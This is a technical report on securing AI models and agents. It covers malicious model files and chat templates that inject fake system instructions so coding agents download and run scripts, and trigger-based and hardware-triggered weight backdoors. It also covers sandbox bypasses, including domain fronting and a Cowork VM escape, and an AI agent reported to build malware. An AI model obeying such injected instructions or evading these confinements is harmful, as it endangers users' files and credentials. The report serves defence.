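ModelScan had a perfect accuracy score, but the score counted only the cases where it returned a verdict. It returned no verdict on 48 of the 70 malicious groups. A company that blocked only the files ModelScan flagged would have admitted all 48. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults suggests rejecting a file when its scan does not finish.

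The other two scanners, Fickling and ModelAudit, caught all 48, but their false alarms weaken the case for using several scanners together. Fickling flagged every group on which it reached a verdict, harmless or not, so its alarms were useless for telling them apart in this test. ModelAudit cleared only five harmless groups. The test was hard on both scanners because most of the harmless files contained custom objects that a cautious scanner might reasonably question. Real models would probably set off fewer false alarms, though the rate Qin and colleagues reported for PickleScan on benign models, 25.1%, is still high.

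### How users read the word "safe"

Digregorio and colleagues also asked people who work with machine learning how they felt about loading shared models. Of the 62 people who answered, the results cover only the 53 who had loaded or shared a model before. Each looked at four short scripts, rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be running them, and gave reasons for any discomfort.

| Script | Average comfort | People worried about the file running code (of 53) |
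|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 |
| PyTorch, weights-only off | 5.9 | 28 |
| PyTorch, weights-only on | 7.0 | 13 |

With safe mode off in Keras or weights-only off in PyTorch, a model file can run any code its author chose. Yet 44 participants worried about Keras and 28 about PyTorch. The names of the settings may explain much of the difference, since "safe mode off" sounds more like a warning than the more technical "weights-only off". The scripts also differed in other ways, and the researchers told participants that the weights-only option requires the model's code to come from elsewhere, which may have made that option seem riskier.

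Four of the nine security specialists still worried about code running with Keras's safe mode on, compared with four of the other 44 participants. Their worry was justified, given the three flaws above. Of all 53 participants, 39 (73.6%) said that a site with scanners, such as Hugging Face, would make them more comfortable.

The survey is small, and the researchers recruited participants through social media and personal contacts, so the percentages may not apply to developers in general. But the gap between 44 worried participants and eight is too large to be due to chance. A setting with a reassuring name can do harm if it makes users stop taking other precautions, such as checking who published a model.

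### When someone switches the loader off

Most users who turn off a safe loader do so because something they need will not load. PyTorch's default allowlist left out something needed by at least one model in 15.4% of the pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues analysed, and users can bypass the resulting error by changing one word. Official documentation sometimes recommends pickle too. XGBoost can save its models as plain JSON, but its developers recommend pickle when several machines share a training job, because the JSON file leaves out some settings needed to continue training.

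Other users don't change the loader's settings but let the repository supply the Python code for its model's architecture. Hugging Face's Transformers library downloads and runs that code if the user sets `trust_remote_code`, even when the weights are in safetensors. The ordinary loading command in PyTorch Hub, a built-in way to fetch models from GitHub, downloads a repository and runs its code without scanning it first.

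An incident in November 2026 shows how much depends on this option. The security firm JFrog found a fake language model on Hugging Face, apparently built by an AI agent called ARTEX that carries out cyberattacks. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the repository tried three ways of running malicious code:

- Its configuration file pointed to malicious Python files, which would run if the user had set `trust_remote_code`.
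- It contained two malicious pickles, which PyTorch's weights-only default blocks.
- Its chat template, a small script that prepares text for the model, tried to break out of the restricted environment in which Transformers runs such scripts. Transformers blocks this too.

A user with current software and default settings would have been safe from all three attacks. Setting the one option would have let the first attack through regardless of the other two defences. The only known victim was the agent itself, which ran the code 14 seconds after uploading it and published its own passwords and keys. A few hours later, the same account uploaded a second model that contained no weights and so had no pickles to scan. Hugging Face showed no warning for it but disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day.

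The malicious code sent what it stole to a repository on Hugging Face. Blocking unfamiliar websites would not have stopped this, because a server that loads models needs access to Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup recommends applying least privilege by letting such servers download from the site but not upload to it. It also recommends PyTorch 2.6 or later, but 2.10.0 is a better minimum because of the bug published in January.

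Leaving the option off is not always enough either. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, describes flaws that the firm Zafran Security found in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library with about seven million downloads a month. Diffusers has the same `trust_remote_code` check, but it made the check at one point and loaded the code at another. This left several ways for the two to disagree:

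- If the user did not specify any custom code, the loader looked for a file called `None.py`, because "None" is Python's word for a missing value. The check did not cover that file, so an attacker only had to put one in the repository.
- The check and the loader used separate downloads, about 0.3 seconds apart. An attacker who changed the configuration in between could get unchecked code to run. Hitting one particular user would take luck, but in a popular repository a brief change would eventually catch somebody.
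- When Diffusers loaded a model from a copy already on the user's disk, it could skip the check altogether.

Version 0.38.0, released on 1 May 2026, closed all of these gaps by moving the check to when the code loads, which applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation. Zafran reported a similar flaw in Transformers, which Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged. Repository content can also run as code outside model loading. The breach of Hugging Face's own servers in July 2026, for example, came through dataset processing.

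### The risk of converting old files

Converting an old pickle to safetensors protects everyone who loads the new file, but the converter has to open the pickle first. According to the safetensors audit, an attack can then happen on the converter's machine instead.

A converter could use the weights-only loader, which should work for plain weights. But the files it refuses are often the ones whose users most need a safer version. Converting those files requires either a longer allowlist or an unrestricted load, which should take place on a disposable machine with no passwords and no network connection.

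A service that converts models for the public is at greater risk than an individual because it routinely handles files from strangers and may hold a credential for proposing changes to other people's repositories. Malicious code in a file could steal this credential, letting an attacker propose altered models under the service's trusted name. The code could also change the weights during conversion, producing a valid safetensors file that contains a different model. Users would therefore need to compare the converted model's outputs with the original's, ideally on a disposable machine.

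### Harmful chat templates

A chat template combines the system instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies into the single block of text that the model reads. It is a small program, written in Jinja, that runs before every reply. GGUF, the usual format for running language models on a personal computer, stores the template inside the model file, while safetensors models usually come with it in a separate file.

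In November 2026, the security researcher Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five with malicious templates. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) traces them to two accounts.

Three of the models targeted people who run coding agents. When the user's message contained "What is", the template added a fake system instruction telling the agent to download a script and run it. The user never saw this text because the chat window shows the conversation before the template changes it. An agent without command-line access could not have carried out the instruction.

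The other two models targeted people directly. Their author attached a Windows program for remote control and password theft to the end of each model file, after the weights, where the loader never reads. The templates were clean at first, but on 26 November the author replaced them with versions containing an instruction to begin every answer with a line of commands. If the user copied that line into PowerShell, the Windows command line, it extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it.

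According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), loading these files did no harm, and neither antivirus software nor pickle scanners flagged them. The restricted environment for templates also worked as intended, since no template reached the operating system. The attacks succeeded because templates are meant to write text that the model will read, and the attackers used that function. In the terms of the first section, the harm was in H(N), the outcomes possible with only the permissions the task needs.

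Safetensors would have stopped part of the second attack, because its loader refuses any file with extra data at the end, but it would not have stopped the malicious templates. These attacks work on many models. Düzgün cites an experiment by Fogel and colleagues (2026) that tested malicious templates, including some that took over an agent's tool calls, on 18 models and four programs for running them.

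The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November, but the number of people harmed is probably much smaller. Some downloads came before the malicious templates were added to the two Windows models, and the attack worked only if the user pasted in a strange command. Five in 3.27 million is also a very low rate, but it does not include subtler templates that are hard to detect with a scan, such as one with an instruction to recommend an insecure software package when a user asks for help with passwords.

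### Weights trained to misbehave

An attacker can also put the harmful behaviour into the weights themselves. For example, they could fine-tune a good coding model on a mix of ordinary requests with ordinary answers and requests containing a rare phrase, whose answers include a tool call that sends the user's files to the attacker. The resulting model would behave normally until the phrase appears. Researchers call this a backdoor.

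A loader cannot detect the change, because only some of the numbers in the file differ, as they do after any further training. The tensors keep the same names, shapes and number types, so the file passes every check in the safetensors loader.

Testing the model is not a reliable way to find a backdoor either. If the trigger phrase is five tokens long (tokens are the words and word fragments a model processes) and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10^25 possible phrases. Trying a million every second would take over 300 billion years. Testers can narrow the search by looking for unusual patterns inside the model or by guessing likely phrases, but failing to find a backdoor is weak evidence that there is none.

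The trigger can be the hardware a model runs on rather than a phrase. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security firm CertiK in which a model makes an attacker's tool calls only on certain hardware. The attack relies on tiny rounding differences. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can change the result. In the standard 64-bit format, adding 1 to 10^16 and then subtracting 10^16 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Different chips often add numbers in different orders, which can change a model's next word when two candidates have nearly equal scores.

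A company might test a model on one type of chip, find nothing wrong, and then run it on another type that activates a backdoor. Testing on the same hardware and software that will run the model would help, but it could still miss a backdoor that also needs a particular phrase. The company can also limit the damage by restricting which tools the model can call.

### What signatures and provenance records add

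A digital signature can show that a model file is the one its publisher released. The publisher computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. Users can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone altered the file on the hosting site or during the download, the check fails.

Signatures work well against impostors, provided users know whose signature to expect. A stranger who uploads a fake version of a famous model can't sign it with the real developer's key. The signature also has to cover the whole repository, because if it covers only the weights, an attacker can change the template, the configuration or the Python files without invalidating the signature.

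Hashes can identify known malicious files even without signatures. By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five models that Düzgün found, but the German news site KIberblick found a copy of one still available on Ollama, another site for downloading models (*Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, 2026). KIberblick recognised the copy without downloading it, because its hash matched that of the malicious file. Matching hashes only finds identical copies, so changing a single byte would have hidden this one.

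Users can also request a fixed version of a repository instead of the latest. This would have prevented the 0.3-second trick against Diffusers, because both downloads would have come from the same version. It would also have protected anyone who had chosen an earlier version from the malicious templates of 26 November, though their file would still have contained the hidden Windows program.

A valid signature does not show that the publisher is honest or careful. The author of the two Windows models could have signed both the clean templates and the malicious ones, and every check would have passed. Signing also would not catch an insider like the ByteDance intern if they tampered with the file before the company signed it.

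Provenance records are meant to fill this gap by listing the earlier model that a model started from, the data its developers used and the code they ran. If a dataset later turns out to contain malicious examples, a company can use these records to find every model trained on it. But an outsider usually has to take the record on trust. Checking it would mean repeating the training, which can cost millions of dollars for a large model, and rounding differences between chips would probably produce slightly different weights anyway. Even an accurate record may list a dataset that someone poisoned without its users' knowledge.

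## How is the code that an agent runs confined?

An agent's shell commands are harder to confine than a model loader because any command may need a compiler, a web server or an unfamiliar package. Developers therefore run these commands in sandboxes, which allow ordinary tools but limit the files, network addresses and system functions those tools can access.

Most of these limits depend on the kernel, the core of an operating system. To open a file or a network connection, a program has to make a system call, a request that the kernel can deny. A sandbox runs on a host computer, and sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel a confined program can still reach.

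### From process sandboxes to virtual machines

The table below runs roughly from the weakest isolation to the strongest.

| Method | What it blocks | What the code still shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox (Seatbelt, bubblewrap, seccomp) | Files, connections and system calls outside a set policy | The kernel, and any files the policy leaves readable |
| Container | The same, plus all files except those packed into the container or mounted from the host | The kernel, and any mounted folders |
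| gVisor | Direct system calls to the host's kernel | A short list of host calls that gVisor itself makes, the processor, and any mounted folders |
| Virtual machine | Direct use of the host's kernel | The hypervisor, the processor, and any mounted folders |

A process sandbox is an ordinary program running under a policy that the host's kernel enforces. Seatbelt, which is built into macOS, restricts the files and connections a program can use. On Linux, bubblewrap starts the program with an empty file system and adds only the folders listed in its options, according to its documentation. Bubblewrap can also hide the host's other processes and disconnect the network. Seccomp, a feature of the Linux kernel, filters the system calls a program makes.

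These sandboxes start quickly and use few resources, but the confined program still makes system calls to the host's kernel. gVisor's developers, who offer an alternative, describe such a program as "one system call away from host compromise", because a bug in any permitted call could let it escape. A filter written for one program can block most calls, but an agent may run almost any development tool, and a filter that permits every call those tools need leaves most of the kernel exposed.

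Containers package a program with its own files and libraries. They rely on the same kernel features as bubblewrap, so they are not much harder to escape. Their main advantage for agents is that the whole agent can run inside one, with access only to the user's files that have been mounted there. shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* explains that containers also share the kernel's network code, file caches and memory management. A bug in how the kernel reads a malformed network packet therefore affects every container on the machine.

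gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host. Its main component, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that reimplements Linux's system calls. For example, when a confined program asks for its own process number, the Sentry looks it up in a table of its own and replies without contacting the host's kernel. The Sentry does make some host calls, but only from a short list. It can't create network sockets on the host unless someone turns on host networking, and it can reach only the files that the container's configuration exposes, with help from a companion process called the Gofer. To break out, an attacker would need to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which share no code. In exchange, programs can't use any kernel feature that gVisor's developers haven't rebuilt, and some run more slowly.

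A virtual machine (VM) runs a complete guest operating system with its own kernel. A program called the hypervisor keeps the VM separate from the host, with help from the processor. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product that gives each coding agent a "microVM", which is a lightweight VM. gVisor's developers call VMs the "gold standard" of isolation but say they use a lot of resources, because each VM has to boot a kernel and reserve memory.

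The ranking is only a rough guide. gVisor's *Security Model* warns against assuming that virtualisation hardware alone makes a system safer. The host must run code that imitates disks and network cards for the guest. This code can be more complicated than a system call, and its bugs can be just as dangerous. None of the four methods reliably stops side-channel attacks, in which a program infers secrets from the behaviour of a processor it shares with other programs.

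### Files, network access and credentials

Strong isolation doesn't help if the sandbox contains everything worth stealing. Developers also have to decide which files, addresses and credentials to let in.

Files from the host usually enter through a mount, which makes a host folder appear inside the sandbox. According to Anthropic, Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, offers three kinds of mount. A read-only mount would suit the invoice task from the first section, since the assistant has no reason to change an invoice. A read-write mount lets the agent create, edit and delete files. The third kind allows writing but not deleting, so the agent can't delete files in a mistaken clean-up, but it may still be able to replace a file's contents with something useless.

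A program that controls access to a mounted folder has to follow symbolic links, which are files that point to another location, and check where they lead before it opens anything. Suppose the invoice folder contains a link called "old" that points to the user's home directory. If the program checks the path "invoices/old/passwords" before following the link, it will approve the path because it begins with a permitted folder, and then open a file outside that folder.

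Network limits usually have two parts. The sandbox removes the confined program's direct route to the network, then provides a single connection to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards permitted traffic. A confined program that doesn't use the proxy therefore can't connect to anything. In Claude Code, the proxy checks the hostname of each connection against an allowlist, according to Anthropic's sandbox documentation. It also blocks most allowed hostnames that resolve to the user's own machine or to the internal address where cloud computers look up information about themselves.

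By default, though, this proxy relies on the hostname that the program supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic. A malicious program could use domain fronting, which means naming an approved host in the visible part of a request and a different one in the encrypted part. This works when both sites use the same content delivery network. A proxy that decrypts traffic can detect it, but the user then has to trust the proxy with the contents of every connection.

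The safest way to protect a credential is to keep it out of the sandbox. Cowork leaves the user's credentials in the host operating system's password store (the keychain) and gives the VM a token that has narrower permissions and works for one session. Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting the user's access. When Claude Code runs in the cloud, a separate proxy holds the user's GitHub token and issues limited credentials to the sandbox, according to Anthropic's comparison of sandbox environments.

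Claude Code can also mask a credential. Programs in the sandbox receive a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real value only in requests to hosts the user has chosen. A malicious script that copies the placeholder cannot use it elsewhere, but while the script runs, it can still send requests to the chosen hosts, and the proxy will authenticate them.

Masking also has a weak default. A user can mask part of a file with a pattern that matches the secret, but if the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code usually lets programs read the real file. Users can block the file in that case instead, which follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

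### Installing a package and running the tests

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to add a date library to a JavaScript project and run the tests. The developer uses Linux and has turned on the sandbox, with the option that lets sandboxed commands run without approval. The model first calls the shell with `npm install` and the library's name, npm being JavaScript's usual package manager. Anthropic's documentation describes the checks that follow:

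1. Claude Code compares the text of the command with the user's permission rules. A rule that forbids the command would stop it here.
2. Bubblewrap starts npm with no direct network access. It can write to the project folder and a temporary folder, and read almost the whole disk.
3. npm tries to contact the package registry through the proxy. The allowlist starts empty, so the command waits while Claude Code asks the developer about the new host.
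4. npm downloads the library, which may include an install script. Any such script runs under the same limits as npm.

The fourth step matters most because the script is a stranger's code. Without confinement, it would have all of the developer's permissions. Confinement stops it from adding itself to the startup file in the developer's home directory. But by default it can still read the developer's cloud credentials, because Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block. Unless the developer has blocked those files, only the network limit prevents the script from sending them to an attacker.

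UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of teaching slides, describes a similar case in which a stranger's proposed code change contains a comment telling AI reviewers to upload the user's private login key. The slides list two barriers that would stop this without anyone having to notice the comment: a file limit that hides the key and a network limit that blocks the upload. With Claude Code's default settings, only the network limit would apply. If the user turns on the mode that skips permission checks, Claude Code allows connections to any host unless a stricter setting is on.

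The model then runs `npm test`. The tests can write to the project folder, but they will fail if they need a database already running on the laptop. On Linux, this is because each sandboxed command gets its own private "localhost", the address a computer uses for itself. Claude may then ask to run the tests again outside the sandbox. The developer would normally get a prompt, but an existing rule that allows `npm test` also approves the unsandboxed run. A developer who added that rule to avoid interruptions may not realise this. A separate setting turns off such retries.

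The project folder can remain dangerous after the command finishes. A malicious script could have changed the project's source code, which will run with full permissions when the developer next starts the program from a normal terminal. Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to files that other tools run or apply automatically, such as Git hooks and code editor settings. It can't protect the source code in the same way, because editing that code is the agent's job.

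The sandbox also covers only shell commands. Claude Code's own file tools follow permission rules instead. Hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments, have the user's full access. So do local MCP servers, programs that give an agent extra tools. For unattended work, Anthropic therefore advises running Claude Code itself inside a container, a VM or a sandbox that wraps the entire process.

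### Anthropic's three designs

In May 2026, Anthropic described how it confines agents in three products, each with a different kind of isolation. It chose each kind based largely on whose computer was at risk and whether the user could judge a command.

On the claude.ai website, code runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts for one session. The code can't reach the user's computer, so the main task is to protect Anthropic's infrastructure and isolate customers from one another. This setup makes the agent less useful, because it has no lasting workspace and can't open local files.

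Claude Code needs those local files. It first ran without a sandbox and asked for approval before every write, command or network connection. Developers can usually understand a shell command, but many soon approved requests without much thought. Anthropic then added a sandbox built on Seatbelt and bubblewrap, and published the sandbox's source code so that others could audit it.

Cowork's users are less likely to know what a line of shell code does, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their judgment. It used a full VM and mounted only the folder the user selected and Claude's settings folder. At first the agent loop, the part of the harness that calls the model and carries out its tool calls, also ran inside the VM. That version had no privileged process outside the VM that could make exceptions. Claude Code has such a process outside its sandbox, and an injected prompt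 or a tired user might cause it to make one.

Anthropic also considered what would happen if the agent gained root (full administrative rights) inside the VM. Four of the six main controls depend on the VM's own kernel, and an agent with root could undo them. The other two would survive because they are enforced from outside the VM. These appear, from Anthropic's summary, to be the hypervisor boundary and vsock, a direct communication channel between the VM and the host. But the hypervisor boundary doesn't protect files that the host shares with the VM. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that researchers with root in the VM could read files across the whole Mac through a shared mount.

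Anthropic later moved the agent loop out of the VM because Cowork stopped working if the VM failed to start, and Claude couldn't help the user fix it. The loop now runs directly on the user's computer, and only shell commands and code that Claude writes run in the VM. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* says that when the VM is unavailable, shell commands fail with the message "workspace unavailable". Failing is safer than Claude Code's default of running commands without a sandbox if the sandbox can't start.

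Anthropic says the move had little effect on security because the VM still confines the code. That is convincing for shell commands but less so for Cowork's built-in file tools, which now run on the host under permission checks in the application. A bug in those checks could expose any file the user can open, whereas the original VM was meant to block access to the rest of the disk.

### How OpenAI's Codex compares

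When OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs on a developer's machine, it uses much the same components: Seatbelt on macOS, and bubblewrap with seccomp on Linux. The defaults differ, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Anthropic's documentation.

| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until the user turns it on | On |
| Network, with the sandbox on | Asks about each new host | Off, and asks before running a command that needs it |
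| If the user enables network access in the settings | Only the domains the user lists | Any address, unless the user also turns on a filtering proxy |
| Git's own folder | Blocks changes to hooks and configuration | Read-only |
| Windows without a Linux layer | No sandbox | Its own Windows sandbox |

Codex is safer for someone who never changes a setting. OpenAI's *Sandbox* confirms that package managers and test runners inherit its limits, so the `npm install` command above would need approval before it could reach the registry. Codex also protects Git's folder more strictly, but this interferes with recording changes in Git, which requires writing to that folder. If users of both tools turn on network access in their settings and change nothing else, Claude Code is safer, because it still restricts domains and Codex does not. OpenAI's policy for its own staff permits expected destinations,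 blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

The cloud version of Codex separates installing packages from running the agent. A setup phase has network access and any passwords or keys the user has configured. Codex then removes those secrets and starts the agent, offline by default. An attacker who injects an instruction while the agent is working therefore can't steal the configured secrets and, unless the user has enabled internet access, can't send data out. But this order doesn't protect against a malicious package, whose install script would run during setup, when both the secrets and the network are available.

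### Settings that ran before the user agreed

When a developer opens a new folder, Claude Code asks whether they trust it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let a project run code before the developer had answered.

In the simplest case, an attacker put a settings file in a project, and the file defined a hook. When a developer downloaded the project to review it and started Claude Code there, Claude Code read the settings and ran the hook before displaying the trust prompt. The sandbox for shell commands would not have stopped the hook, because hooks run outside it.

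NVD records a flaw of this kind with a severity of 8.7 out of 10, fixed in version 1.0.111. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes another flaw, in which just asking Yarn, also a JavaScript package manager, for its version number could run code specified in the project's Yarn configuration. This could happen before the user accepted the risk of working in the folder.

Anthropic's fix delayed reading and running a project's configuration until the user had agreed to trust the folder. But a related flaw became public in March 2026. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026), a project's settings could select the mode that skips permission checks. Claude Code read that setting before deciding whether to ask about trust, so it never asked, and the user had no chance to refuse. The flaw didn't run code by itself.

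All of these flaws arose because the program parsed untrusted input before a boundary was in place. A settings file from a stranger's project is untrusted input even though it is already on the user's disk. Anthropic advises developers to treat opening a project or loading its configuration like a request arriving from the internet. A user can get some protection by starting the whole agent inside a VM or container before opening an unfamiliar project. A malicious hook would then run inside it, with access only to what the user had put there.

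Even after a user trusts a project, its settings can change only some of the sandbox's protections. Since version 2.1.285, a project can no longer turn unsandboxed retries back on after the user has turned them off, according to Anthropic's documentation. Projects also can't switch off the file limits or direct the proxy to send a masked credential anywhere. But unless an administrator requires the sandbox, a project can still list commands to run outside it.

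### Standard tools and custom code

Anthropic concluded that the standard isolation tools (gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors) had held in all three products, and that the flaws were in software it had built around them. In its most consequential incident, a custom proxy failed and let data leave through an approved domain. Anthropic attributes this difference to the standard tools having withstood skilled attackers for far longer than AI agents have existed. The flaws in Claude Code's startup also fit this pattern.

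The proxy example only partly supports this explanation, because the mistake was more in the policy than in the code. The proxy checked each connection's destination against the allowlist, as Anthropic had designed it to, and a long-established proxy with the same list and check would also have let the data through. Standard tools don't remove that risk, because someone still has to configure them. Bubblewrap's developers warn that its protection is "entirely determined by the arguments" another program passes to it, and in a new agent product that program is usually new code. Before launching code execution on claude.ai, Anthropic therefore focused its security review on the parts it had built around gVisor.

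## How can an agent's tool calls be limited to what the task needs?

A sandbox can restrict an agent to the mail service, but an email reporting the invoice total to the accounts department and one forwarding every invoice to a stranger use the same connection. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, note that a sandbox may stop a command that erases the whole disk but cannot determine whether the user's task authorises a particular email. Ordinary access tokens are also too coarse, since a typical one permits sending email to anyone.

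The harness receives each tool call with the tool's name, the recipient and the text in separate fields, so a check there can compare the call with the task. Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in where to put this check. A check close to the model can use more information about the task, but the agent may find a way around it. Moving the check closer to the mail service makes it harder to bypass, but the service often receives only a valid credential and no record of what the user asked for.

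### Five levels of permission

Surapani and colleagues divide least privilege for tool calls into five levels. The table applies them to the invoice task from the first section.

| Level | What it limits | In the invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the model can see | File reading, addition and email, but no shell or browser |
| Invocation | Whether this step needs the tool | No email until there is a total to report |
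| Arguments | The file, recipient, amount or text in the call | Files in the invoice folder, and the accounts address |
| Returned data | How much of a tool's output reaches the model | Amounts due, without the suppliers' bank details |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent inherits | A sub-agent that reads invoices cannot send email |

The tool inventory is the easiest level to control. A defence called Tool Filter asks a model at the start which tools the task needs and removes the rest. In a test reported in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), this cut successful prompt injections from 152 to 20. But it cannot stop an attack that uses only the tools the task needs. For an invoice task that requires email, the filter must keep the email tool, so the agent can still email anyone.

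Limiting the data that tools return keeps secrets and malicious instructions away from the model. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) built a proxy that removes records and fields from a tool's response before the model reads it. They tested it with four models on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work. A trial failed if protected data reached the model or appeared in its answer, or if a forbidden change went through. In the main comparison, the failure rate fell from 57.6% to 0.2%, while the share of requests the agents fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9%. Removing a value does not always keep it secret. Four answers contained a protected value that the agent had worked out from other information, and in another trial an agent learned something from the number of records returned.

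Delegation goes wrong when an agent hands a task to another agent without passing on the task's limits. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox, and one message requests a payment. The agent forwards this request to a finance sub-agent without passing on the user's read-only limit. The payment service accepts the sub-agent's call because the sub-agent holds a valid payment credential. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy, with two programs in place of one compiler. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that the harness can prevent this without consulting a model, by checking that a sub-agent's permissions are a subset of the delegating agent's.

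### Progent: rules for tools and their arguments

Progent, a system by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, works mainly at the levels of tools and arguments. It places a checker between the agent and its tools, with a policy made of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on the arguments. A simplified policy for the invoice task might look like this:

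| Effect | Tool | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | list_files | The folder is "invoices" |
| Allow | read_file | The path is a PDF directly inside "invoices" |
| Allow | add | None |
| Allow | send_email | The recipient is accounts@example.com and there are no attachments |

Suppose the agent has added up the invoices and calls send_email with the accounts address and the text "Invoice total: 9,000". Progent collects the rules for that tool and puts any "forbid" rules first, though this policy has none. It then checks the call's arguments against the conditions. Both conditions hold, so the email goes out.

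Suppose an invoice contains the white text from the first section, and the agent follows it by calling read_file on "home/passwords.txt". The policy has a rule for read_file, but the call doesn't meet its condition, and no other rule matches. Progent follows the principle of fail-safe defaults and blocks any call that no rule allows. It returns an error that explains the block and tells the agent to continue with the user's task. Progent would also block an attempt to post to a website, because the policy has no rule for web requests. It makes these decisions without a language model, so persuasive wording cannot change them.

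The rules cover only what appears in the call. They would not catch the symbolic-link trick from the previous section, so the agent still needs a sandbox. Progent would also allow an email reporting a false total to accounts. Shi and colleagues treat attacks that need only the task's own permissions as out of scope.

### How Progent handles changes to the policy

A task's needs can change halfway through, as with the credit note in the first section, so Progent has a language model propose policy changes during the task. Progent first asks the model whether a given tool call could make a change necessary, without showing it the call's result. If the answer is yes, and only then, the model reads the result and drafts a new policy.

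That result may contain an attacker's text, so Progent checks whether the draft policy allows any tool call that the current policy doesn't. If there are no new calls, the change is a narrowing and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise, the change is an expansion and needs approval, even if it also removes some permissions.

Progent compares the two sets of allowed calls with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. Listing every call wouldn't work because the number of possible file names and messages is unlimited. For each tool, the solver checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one does not. If the new policy adds the folder "credit-notes", reading "credit-notes/17.pdf" is such a call, and the change needs approval. If the new policy only limits the agent to three named invoices, no such call exists.

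As a result, the agent's permissions can only shrink between one approval and the next. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. It guarantees that an attacker cannot widen the policy silently, but whoever approves an expansion may still choose badly.

### CaMeL: a program fixed in advance

Progent checks the contents of a tool call but not where they came from. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), addresses this by using two language models to separate the plan from the data. The first reads only the user's request and writes a program of tool calls. The second has no tools and only extracts information from text. CaMeL also tracks where each value in the program came from, so that a policy can take this into account.

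For the invoice task, the program would read each file, have the second model extract the amount due, add the amounts and email the total to accounts. White text in an invoice might fool the second model, but it could not add a step that reads passwords, because CaMeL fixes the steps before opening any invoice.

An attacker can still influence the values that pass through those steps. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this in a simulated smart home. The owner asked CaMeL to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker had added text to the message stating a different ID, and CaMeL gave the attacker access.

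Tracking where each value came from does not easily solve this. A policy could refuse any ID that came from a message, but the owner had specifically asked for the ID in the message. The same problem arises when a user tells an agent to pay the account number printed on an invoice. A defence would need a second source for the number, such as a list of known suppliers.

### FIDES: labels for trust and secrecy

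FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the agent plan as it goes. It uses information-flow control, which means attaching labels to data and checking them before the data can affect an action. Each piece of data has two labels:

- The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted". Anything derived from several sources is untrusted if any one of them is.
- The confidentiality label lists who may read the data. Anything derived from several sources may go only to people on every source's list. If Ana and accounts can read an invoice, and Ana and the personnel department can read a salary file, only Ana can read a summary of both.

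Two basic rules use these labels. The first permits an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced it. The second permits the agent to send data only to people on that data's list of readers. It would not prevent an injection from taking control of the agent, but it would limit what the attacker could learn.

Applied simply, the first rule would disable most agents, because once the model has read one stranger's email, everything it writes afterwards could reflect that email and FIDES would have to treat it as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables. In the invoice task, the planning model would receive a placeholder instead of the invoice text. It could have an isolated model with no tools extract the amounts and add them up, then put the placeholder for the total into an email. The planning model would choose the email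 tool and the accounts address without reading any invoice. The policy can require the tool choice and the recipient to be trusted while accepting an untrusted message body.

Some tasks depend on what the untrusted text says, such as emailing accounts only if an invoice is overdue. For these, FIDES can restrict the isolated model's answer to yes or no. A malicious invoice could still cause a wrong answer, but it couldn't pass on an instruction, and a policy may allow that much influence. The labels don't cover everything an observer could infer from which tools the agent calls.

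*Flowsh* (2026) applies the same kind of labels to a shell for agents and describes a looser policy that requires an action to satisfy only one of the two rules. Data could then go to someone outside its list of readers only if no untrusted text had influenced the decision to send it.

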